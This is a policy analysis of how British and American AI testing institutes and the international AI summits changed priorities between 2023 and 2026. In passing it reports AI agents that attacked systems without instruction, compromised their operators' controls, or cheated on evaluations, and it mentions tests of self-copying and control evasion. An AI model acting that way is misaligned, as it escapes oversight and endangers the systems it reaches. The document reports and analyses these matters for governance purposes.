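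Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a downgrade of ethics. He argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, the largest internet platforms would make choices about that data out of public view.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the prospect of research into the security flaws of AI used for defense. But she warned that superficial tests "under the banner of security" could get military systems declared safe before they were ready, and she wanted the evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. Her objection would apply even if the institute had kept all its old priorities.

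The fear about loss of control arose because none of the risks listed in the announcement involved an AI system acting against human wishes. Given that omission, Meyer (2025), in the Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, made a fair observation on the day of the announcement that the institute no longer seemed to be focusing on the danger of AI "running amok".

Some of these critics had something to lose. The founding paper named the Ada Lovelace Institute among the organizations whose work the tests of social effects would build on. Yackee's survey of American interest groups is a reason to be cautious when losers say a process was rigged. But Birtwistle made a different claim, that a job had been left with no one responsible for it, and anyone can check that without knowing why ministers acted.

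### Loss of control stayed and bias went

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* in May 2025, and the trade association techUK (2025) summarized it. Comparing the agenda with the 2023 priorities shows what happened to each subject.

| Subject in the 2023 paper | Closest subject in the 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Hacking | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Dual-use science |
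| Cybercrime | Criminal misuse, now a domain covering many kinds of crime |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Human influence |
| Effects on democracy and institutions | Societal resilience, in part |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems |
| Bias and discrimination | None |
| Privacy | None |

The claim that the renaming ended work on loss of control therefore fails a hoop test. The agenda describes 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet, and planned research on whether models can get around developers' controls. The institute's alignment team, which studies how to make AI systems behave as intended, wrote in an institute post that its work addressed the risk of systems pursuing very harmful courses of action outside human control.

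Funding followed the agenda, which is stronger evidence of the institute's priorities than the text alone. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced grants of up to £200,000 and listed oversight and control of highly capable systems among their purposes. The institute then started the Alignment Project, an international fund. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the project had grown to more than £27 million and some 60 research projects by the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

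By late 2026 loss of control had become the institute's most prominent public message. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), described the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, addressed to Burnham, who had taken office in July. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, and that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Burnham made human control the core principle of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. He also asked the institute to publish details of new international standards, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. These events are weak evidence of Kyle's intentions in February 2025, because a different prime minister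 was in charge by then. The agenda and grants of spring 2025 are better evidence.

Much of the shift was from some broader harms to others. Fraud and child sexual abuse gained a team, while bias, discrimination and privacy lost priority. Meyer's claim that the institute was no longer watching societal risks turned out to be too strong. The institute went on to publish a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, which it still featured on its website in October 2026. Its publications list for spring 2026 includes work on sycophancy (the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear) and a partnership with Microsoft that covers societal resilience.

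### Budget and staff

The institute is well funded. In June 2026, the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported roughly 100 employees and £360 million in total government funding. In October 2026, the government promised a further £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the annual budget listed in June.

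These totals aren't divided by team, so they can't show whether the share for loss of control rose or fell, or whether work on crime displaced work on bias. It would have done so if, for example, ten people were studying bias in January 2025 and the criminal misuse team took over their posts. If nobody was studying bias, ministers changed only the wording of a document. Meyer reports that the institute had invited grant applications on subjects such as AI reinforcing social biases in transport or emergency services, so it had done at least something on bias. A list of staff and grants by subject for 2024 would show how much.

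The budget's growth weakens the argument that the institute had to cut its work on bias to fund work on crime. A body with a fixed budget might face that choice, but £66 million a year would pay for a few people to test leading models for discrimination without much harm to its other work.

### Whether another department took over

Kyle named two replacements. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports technical and social remedies for bias, and the department's work on "AI assurance" is meant to help the economy adopt AI safely. He gave no budget for either in the letter or the statement, and didn't say either would expand to take on the work the institute was giving up. His claim that the work continued elsewhere is unproven without spending records from before and after February 2025.

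Even with a generous budget, the replacements might not have filled the gap, because they do a different job. The institute tests the most advanced models, often before their public release, and the founding paper explained that outsiders couldn't verify the tests that companies ran on their own models. A program that helps organizations build fairer tools doesn't have that access to the models. Another public body would have had to test leading models for bias itself to replace what the 2023 paper promised.

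In July 2026, Burnham scrapped the department that Kyle was relying on and merged its responsibilities into a new business department, as ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reports. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, along with AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The reorganization can't show that Kyle's assurance was insincere, but it means that anyone who wants to hold the government to it must first find out which ministry took over the work.

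### Five explanations for the change

**Clarifying the mandate** explains most of what happened. Weapons, hacking and loss of control were in the 2023 paper, and the institute kept them after the renaming. The paper also gave a reason to favor them: only governments can run tests that depend on secret national security knowledge. It directed the institute to concentrate on research that others couldn't or wouldn't do, and universities can study bias without a security clearance. This explanation can't account for the insistence that bias had never been a priority, since ministers could have said that they were narrowing the remit.

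Kyle was right that capabilities were rising, and this was a reason for the institute to do more work on cyberattacks and weapons. But he offered no evidence to support the other half of the decision, such as evidence that bias had become less harmful or that testing for it had stopped being useful.

**Pleasing the new American administration.** Meyer read the change as part of a British strategy of aligning with President Trump, and the timing fits. Earlier that week, Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that he wasn't there to talk about AI safety, and Britain had joined the United States in declining to sign the summit's statement. Ministers also disowned work on freedom of speech, which was not one of the four priorities of 2023 and had never formally been the institute's task. They may have had American listeners in mind, or British ones who thought that studying misinformation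 led to censorship.

The phrase could plausibly have been meant for either of two audiences, so it is only weak evidence of a wish to please Washington and wouldn't justify an accusation. The correspondence between British and American officials from January and February 2025 could justify one, especially if it contained a request. An elected government may decide that good relations with an ally matter more than tests for bias, but it should tell Parliament so, and Kyle gave Parliament other reasons.

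Growth policy probably shaped the presentation of the change more than the institute's program. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised new jobs and prosperity, but added that none of it was possible without mitigating AI's risks. A ministry that wanted safety research out of the way of investment would have been unlikely to keep the work on loss of control, which produces the most alarming conclusions. The growth argument also predated Kyle, since the Conservatives' founding paper had said that safer AI would lead to wider adoption.

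**The security agencies** gained a closer partner, and the Home Office gained a joint research team. The institute's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. But he shared the leadership with people from other backgrounds, such as Jade Leung, who once led a governance team at OpenAI. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced her promotion that September. If the agencies had set the agenda to suit themselves, it would probably have narrowed toward hacking and weapons, and the institute's studies of sycophancy and political persuasion don't fit that well. However, the institute keeps much of its research private, so its published work may understate the agencies' influence. Drafts of the renaming announcement with the agencies' comments would be more informative.

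The agreement with Anthropic is weaker evidence of capture than it looks. It concerned public services and was negotiated by a separate body, the government's Sovereign AI unit. Ministers like to group announcements, so the fact that it was announced on the same day as the renaming is only weak evidence of a link. A company might want to avoid embarrassing findings about bias, but it would have at least as much reason to stop the institute's other tests. The New York Times reports that the institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Claude. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining the institute.

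The companies' later role deserves more attention. The institute has no power to compel them and depends on them for access to unreleased models. OpenAI has given the Alignment Project £5.6 million, about a fifth of the project's funds, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the project's backers. This money came too late to explain the February 2025 decision, but it could influence which questions researchers ask next. Because it pays for work on catastrophic risk, a critic of that agenda could cite it as Francis cited the Garland Fund's grants.

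### A verdict for each benchmark

Agenda capture has not been shown. No published document shows a more powerful party asking for the change, and most of the program fits the institute's 2023 remit. Most likely, ministers narrowed the institute toward the work it already did most, and chose what to disown partly for political reasons. Whether they were right to drop bias depends on the benchmark used to judge the decision.

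| Benchmark | Verdict on dropping bias | Record that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | A departure from the 2023 paper, but one that ministers could lawfully make, since no statute fixed the remit | A binding commitment to Parliament that the institute would test for bias |
| Expected harm per unit of effort | Undecided, because Kyle compared neither harms nor costs | An internal estimate of what testing for bias cost and what harm it prevented |
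| What the public wants | Unsupported, because Kyle cited public expectations but no survey | A British poll from before 2025 that forced a choice between these subjects |
| Scientific judgment | Undecided: the International AI Safety Report, which Kyle cited, supports work on loss of control but doesn't require dropping bias | Advice given before the decision by the institute's scientists or its advisory board |
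| People already harmed or excluded | A departure for victims of discrimination, though victims of fraud and child sexual abuse gained | Proof that another public body took over testing leading models for bias |
| Fair procedure | Doubtful, because Parliament received the reasons ten days after the announcement | Notes showing that ministers consulted affected groups beforehand |

People who judge by expected harm could still come to favor the decision, but those who start from the claims of people already harmed have good grounds to oppose it. The verdict on catastrophic risk is firmer, and only staffing figures showing that the teams working on loss of control shrank after February 2025 would overturn it. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording is broad enough to include bias,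 so a minister could restore work on bias without changing the institute's mission or name.

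## Worked example: the US AI Safety Institute and its two new names

The United States government has renamed its AI testing office twice. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in the autumn of 2026. Both new names leave out "safety". The larger changes came between the two renamings, when White House officials removed the center's director after four days in the job and told the center to stop publishing assessments of AI models.

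Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no law defines the center's responsibilities. The best available benchmark for the first renaming is therefore the office's founding aims. For everything later, it is the list of tasks the Commerce Department published in June 2025. Both benchmarks are weak because a commerce secretary can replace them with a press release, so it also matters whether the government gave public reasons for each change.

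### The first renaming

The original institute studied the risks of AI and advised on reducing them, according to PubKGroup's *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* says it had an initial budget of $10 million and no direct regulatory authority. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it later tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart.

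Only the first of the two new names kept the word "safety". On May 29, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that an early draft of the press release left the office with largely the same responsibilities. Two days earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had described the office as a place to ask "Is this a safe model?", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. He added that the government would not regulate the models.

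The June 3 announcement, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was harsher. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He gave no example, and the complaint doesn't fit an institute that couldn't regulate anyone.

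The task list in the same statement gives a different impression from the name. The center would test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", all areas of catastrophic risk. It would also look for hidden backdoors in foreign adversaries' AI systems and compare those systems with American ones. The list doesn't mention discrimination, privacy or jobs, and its only possible reference to loss of control is to "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie's post for an advocacy group, includes a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission." That description was accurate for weapons and cyberattacks, but more doubtful for the rest of the Institute's work.

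Two parts of the list deserve suspicion. The first is the word "demonstrable", which sets a standard of proof. Testers can measure a model's hacking ability, but in 2025 the case for worrying about loss of control still rested largely on forecasts, so requiring demonstration favors work on hacking over work on loss of control. The second is the instruction to protect American companies from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. An office that tests companies' models and also represents those companies' interests overseas has a reason to avoid embarrassing them.

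Companies clearly stood to gain from the change, but no published document shows that they asked for it. An elected government announced it openly as part of its innovation policy, and that government's values are the most likely explanation. The change was legitimate by the standard of a lawful mandate, but it was a loss by the standard of priority for people already harmed. The size of that loss depends on how much work the old institute had been doing on those harms. The drafts written between May 29 and June 3 would show who removed "safety" and whether anyone outside the government had suggested doing so.

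### Two directors in four months

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became the center's director. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times, says some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Transformer also says antipathy toward the company was part of the reason.

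They have some support from Transformer's report that Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety that summer. A career at an AI company therefore didn't disqualify someone from working there. The comparison is imperfect because a director is more visible and has more power. If officials did remove Burns because of his former employer, they treated him unfairly and probably made the job harder to fill. But the center kept testing the same kinds of risk, so his removal by itself wasn't a shift in its agenda.

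In May the center, which had completed over 40 evaluations by then, announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. According to the Hindustan Times reprint, White House officials had it take the announcement down while they finished an executive order on testing. The public got no explanation, but Transformer's sources said that testing went on as before. Hostility to Anthropic can't explain the removal, because the agreements were with three of its competitors.

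Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily, and the center still had no permanent leader in November. A long vacancy can be a sign of neglect, but neglect alone doesn't usually lead people to dismiss an office's director or edit its website.

### The halt to published assessments

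President Trump signed the order on June 2. It asks companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. The following week, the Hindustan Times reprint reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order.

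The halt was partial. On July 17 the center released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and six days later it published a joint study with Britain's AI Security Institute, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Both models are Chinese. The center also issued guidance in October, so Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) was too broad in stating in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of AI news that autumn included no model assessment newer than the July study of Kimi K3.

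A government that wants to show that America is ahead has an obvious reason to keep publishing results about Chinese models. It might also have a security reason to withhold results about American ones. The July study weakens the security explanation, because it included combined results for the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that those models, with their safeguards switched off, achieved the most severe kind of exploit in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. If officials feared revealing how well American models can hack, they would presumably have removed those figures.

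Combined figures hide which company's model has the weakest safeguards. The British institute publishes results for named American models, as it did for two OpenAI models in December. The gap in the American record may predate the halt, though, since the center's spring assessment was also of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. A list of every assessment the center wrote before June 2026, published or not, would show whether American models dropped out of its published assessments that month or had seldom appeared in them.

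Industry influence explains the halt poorly. Companies avoid embarrassment when nobody publishes their test results, but OpenAI had been urging officials to preserve the center's power, and that same month it publicly called for the center to have more resources. Its reasons were selfish, because the center was a civilian tester it already knew and was less likely to delay a release than national security officials were. The venture capitalist David Sacks, then advising the White House, warned that overzealous testing by anyone could slow innovation. Neither position was a request for the center to keep testing but stop publishing.

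**Control by security officials** fits better. People who spoke to the Journal said some in the administration believed that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation, and that the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. A national security memo released the week before discussed AI threats and named security officials but not the center. This is evidence of a motive, a means and an action, though the account of the motive comes from unnamed people who may have been on the losing side.

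The June 2025 task list requires the center to evaluate models but not to publish the results, so the halt broke with its practice but not its mandate. It is also normal for officials to pause for a few weeks while they design a new process, but the pause becomes harder to defend as it lengthens. MeriTalk, citing Axios, reported in August that the White House had met its deadline for a voluntary testing framework, and three months later the center's assessments of American models were still missing.

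The framework also remains secret. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government withheld key documents about it from the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit. A refusal alone would be weak evidence about motives, but it is stronger evidence when it follows an agreement, unless the agreement allowed for it.

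The halt to publishing comes closest to capture of all the changes at the center. It fails the standard of fair procedure because the public and Congress received no adequate reason for it. But Cairncross worked for an elected president who is entitled to decide which of his offices handles a risk, and nobody has shown that Cairncross acted to benefit his own office rather than on the president's instructions. The written order to stop publishing, if there was one, is the record most likely to show why he acted.

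### Six to one or eight to one

The center also has much less money than its British counterpart, though published estimates of the gap differ. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times the center's, while the Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the center's.

They differ mainly in what they count as the center's money. Congress gives the center $10 million a year. Transformer adds half of a $10 million loan from a government fund for modernizing technology, which the center is spending over two years, for a total of about $15 million. The British institute's £66 million a year is about $88 million at an assumed rate of $1.33 to the pound:

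- Without the loan: 88 / 10 = 8.8
- With the loan: 88 / 15 = 5.9

The first result is closer to nine than eight, so the Associated Press probably used a lower exchange rate or an older British figure. Transformer's ratio is a better guide to what the two offices could spend in 2026, while the Associated Press's is a better guide to what they can count on once the loan is gone. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times the staff. Since it has almost six times the money, it can spend up to twice as much per person.

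None of this shows a shift in priorities. If the EA Crux Project's figure is right, the office has had the same $10 million since the Biden administration, and only inflation has reduced it. Neglect is a good explanation for the size of the budget, but the neglect began before either renaming.

NIST does have money for other AI work. It gave the research organization MITRE an award for centers meant to raise manufacturing productivity and speed up the use of AI, and NIST's acting director at the time described the goal as removing "barriers to American AI innovation". That suggests what the parent agency values, but anyone claiming that the award displaced testing would have to show that the money could otherwise have gone to testing.

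Some members of Congress have tried to raise the center's budget. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the center's role into law and increase its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed the committee to propose. Britain would still spend more than four times as much on its own institute. Another draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorize $100 million, more than the British institute's annual budget, but its sponsors had not introduced it by July.

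### After Mythos and the summer's incidents

The half of the symmetry check that covers responses to alarming evidence is easier to apply here, because most of the important evidence in 2026 was alarming. The administration had promised not to limit innovators, but it did respond to this evidence. After Anthropic's Mythos model showed how well AI could hack, Trump signed the June order on testing. The government then forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after talks with officials, according to MeriTalk. A government acting for companies that wanted to play down the danger would probably not have done any of this.

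It also responded to the summer's incidents, when AI agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. In September, company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the accord's four commitments: controls to keep models from hacking in unintended ways, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord is voluntary, and the Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance.

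The center's own response was more substantial. It wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The document covers cases in which AI agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise their operators' controls. It advises developers to block channels through which an agent could copy a model, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and notify the government of incidents. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an article by lawyers in National Law Review, calls it the first government effort of its kind.

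This is work on loss of control by an office whose name and task list don't mention the subject. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the work to a recommendation in the White House's AI plan of July 2025, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes a meeting of more than 400 people in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. So the work wasn't only a reaction to the summer's events, and the phrase "demonstrable risks" didn't stop the center from working on loss of control. Still, voluntary guidance is weaker evidence of a priority than a new team or a larger budget would be.

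The other half of the check, the response to reassuring evidence, is hard to apply because the government didn't publish the tests behind its decisions. When it considered letting Anthropic restore access to its models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, pressed the Commerce Department to work with the company. They may have seen evidence that the models were safer than feared, or been thinking about business.

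The center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the model went offline, and officials briefed Fall on what it could do, but Transformer concludes that the evaluations hardly influenced the outcome. Transformer also reports that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. That comparison is suggestive but not conclusive, because the center may have given the companies findings that it didn't want them to publish.

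The response was also narrow. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The government responded to alarming evidence about hacking with orders and guidance, but alarming evidence about discrimination would still fall outside the center's task list.

### The second renaming

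On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order's stated purpose, in the text published in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, is to reflect the technology's capabilities and the opportunities it creates. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* explains that the new term covers exactly the same systems as the legal definition of AI.

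The center had its new name by mid-October. Other agencies changed their wording too, including the National Science Foundation, whose page on AI research is now NSF's *Super Intelligence*. Because the president imposed the change on the whole government, it is almost no evidence of his plans for one small office. His order doesn't explain the new word "Advancing" or the move of "Innovation" ahead of "Standards", but the arrangement of words in an acronym is also weak evidence of those plans.

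The second renaming changed how the center was presented but left its priorities the same, so there is no shift in agenda that capture would need to explain. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches the one from June 2025, except that it replaces "AI" with "SI" and says the center works with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The same page features a research post about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, which an office that cared only about promoting the technology would be unlikely to choose.

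Two related bodies also dropped "safety" from their names. NIST's group of outside companies and researchers began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. When NIST relaunched it, NIST said it would focus on "AI innovation and adoption", but gave it six task groups on the measurement and evaluation of AI. It is now the NIST SI Consortium. Executive Gov reports that the consortium's Task Group 8, which works on monitoring and containing AI agents, commented on the October guidance. If the task groups are numbered consecutively, the consortium has added groups since the relaunch, including at least one on loss of control.

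The second body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments set up in 2024 to coordinate their testing. NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. Its members include Britain, which had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name, so we would need to see the members' correspondence before attributing the new name to American pressure. The network has since published a list of good practices and open questions about measurement, and, as with the first body, its work has changed less than its name.

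### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. So White House control began around April, the month Burns lost his job, not with the new name. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

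This could plausibly strengthen the center. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the president's staff make decisions on AI. The Mythos episode supports the official's point, since the center had the expertise but others made the decision. Staff who work near the president are more likely to be heard, and some observers told the Associated Press the center might also get more money.

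The British institute is some evidence for this. Jade Leung, one of its leaders, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute has kept publishing unflattering results about American models since it moved into the Cabinet Office.

Unlike the British arrangement, the American one is informal, so no published rule stops a White House official from altering or burying a finding. Critics fear this would happen in deference to the industry. The American arrangement could also weaken the center by moving three senior people out of it, since the center has only about thirty technical staff if Transformer was counting the British institute's hundred or so technical staff.

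Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, increasingly controls the offices above the center. Trump put him in charge of AI policy in October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In November, he was also due to run Cairncross's old office until the Senate confirmed a new director, according to *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office* (DiMolfetta, 2026). This makes control by security officials a better explanation than it was in June, although an elected president chose Clayton too.

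It is too early to say whether the move captured the center or promoted it. The best evidence that closeness to the White House had helped would be a published assessment of a named American model, with results that both its developer and the White House would have preferred to withhold. A bigger budget wouldn't settle the question, because a well-funded office that reports only in private could serve the White House and still leave the public uninformed.

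## Worked example: the international AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

No treaty or statute sets the purpose of the international AI summits. Each host writes its own program, and the closest thing to a mandate is the declaration that 28 countries and the European Union agreed to at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023. The word "risk" appears 18 times in that declaration and never in the one from New Delhi in 2026.

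### Four hosts and their guests

Britain called the first summit "to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK Government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented the meeting as a way to seize AI's opportunities while reassuring people that governments would keep them safe.

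*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as special concerns. It also calls issues such as fairness, bias and privacy "critically important" and welcomes policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. It mentions employment once, in a list of areas where AI was already in use, and contains no investment pledges.

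China, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all joined that declaration, so Bletchley was less of a rich countries' club than its critics suggest. The second day's session on testing new models was more exclusive. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies at that session, but not China, India or any country in Africa or Latin America.

The same ten countries and the EU agreed to the next declaration, the UK Government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). South Korea, which hosted the May 2024 summit with Britain, added innovation and inclusivity to safety as goals. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reports that President Yoon Suk Yeol also promoted plans for a Korean AI safety institute. In the declaration, the leaders supported cooperation between such institutes and wanted to narrow digital divides, but did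 not mention jobs or investment.

A larger group of ministers met the next day. They came from 19 countries, according to the Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. Their statement, published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, stressed the need to guard against "the full spectrum of AI risks". Sixteen companies separately promised to publish safety frameworks defining which risks they considered intolerable. The Seoul summit therefore added subjects without obviously removing any.

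France and India co-chaired the February 2025 summit in Paris. Business Standard (2025) reports that 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The signatories' priorities included wider access, help for developing countries, less concentrated markets and good effects on work. On catastrophic risk, they did little more than praise the two earlier summits and note the voluntary commitments made there. President Emmanuel Macron used the occasion to announce about €109 billion of investment in French AI.

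India then organized the New Delhi summit around seven themes, including skills, access, science and economic growth. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) explains why reports disagree about the number of signatories. By February 21, 88 countries and organizations had endorsed the declaration, and three more countries joined within days. The copy posted by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), lists 89, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia.

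### Counting words in the declarations

The table shows how many times each word appears in three of the declarations, excluding titles, headings, annexes and lists of countries. The counts include words in the names of other documents mentioned in the text.

| Word | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, risks | 18 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 15 | 12 | 0 |
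| Catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inclusive, inclusivity, inclusion | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Sustainable | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Access, accessible, accessibility | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Employment, workforce, skills, skilling, reskilling | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Voluntary | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The Seoul text is only about half as long as Bletchley's, so "safety" made up a larger share of its words. New Delhi's declaration is longer than Seoul's, so length can't explain its zeros.

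A change of vocabulary could explain some of them. The New Delhi declaration has a passage of about 100 words headed "Secure and Trusted AI", in which governments recognize the importance of security and of "industry-led voluntary measures". But the passage doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so the governments hadn't simply renamed the dangers discussed at Bletchley.

The zeros for "inclusive", "sustainable" and "human rights" are more surprising. If concern for excluded countries had displaced concern about catastrophe, those words should have become more common. Access and skills did become more prominent, but in the declaration the governments mostly "take note" of voluntary projects on those subjects and commit no money to them.

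### The case that investment took over

Critics of the later summits think hosts and companies turned a safety forum into a trade fair. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement at the time. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, wrote that science pointed to major risks soon enough that leaders needed to take them much more seriously, and that they had failed to do so at the summit.

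Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments." India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Companies had promised safety frameworks at Seoul, but their New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments concern evidence about AI's effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’* (2026).

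The critics are right that the evidence by February 2026 gave no reason to drop catastrophic risk. Lack of time didn't justify dropping it either, since the New Delhi meeting lasted six days and Bletchley only two. India could have kept a session for leaders on catastrophic risk and still had more time than Britain for everything else.

The critics are less convincing about who caused the shift. Investment pledges show that hosts and companies gained from the summits, but a government can announce a data center and sign a warning about bioweapons on the same day. Amodei runs one of the companies with the most to gain from investment, so his complaint also counts against the idea that the companies wanted the same thing. He did have other interests in the outcome, since he also wanted the summits to discuss how democracies could stay ahead in AI. He listed economic disruption among the neglected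 subjects, so he wasn't asking for a return to catastrophic risks alone.

### The case for a wider forum

In New India Samachar's *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), the Indian government described its aims as equity, access and global cooperation. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents the change as a broadening of focus, from frontier risks and safeguards to uses of AI that could help poorer countries develop. On this view, Britain had chosen the subject and the guests, and later hosts corrected both choices.

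The lists of signatories support part of this argument. Of the 87 countries on the embassy's list, 61 weren't at Bletchley. The number of African countries rose from 3 to 12. The newcomers had never agreed to spend the summits on frontier risk, and many come from regions where few people use AI. The paper on the UN's Global Digital Compact makes the same case for countries that had no part in ranking the dangers. When a forum admits new members, its agenda is likely to change, and by the standard of fair procedure it should.

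But the arrival of new members justifies only the changes they wanted. They had good reason to ask for access, and nothing in the published record suggests that they asked the others to stop mentioning risk. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi text, including France, South Korea, India and Switzerland, all past or future hosts. In 2023 these 26 governments had made a non-binding resolution to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks. The arrival of new members doesn't fully justify their decision to endorse a text in 2026 that didn't contain the word "risk".

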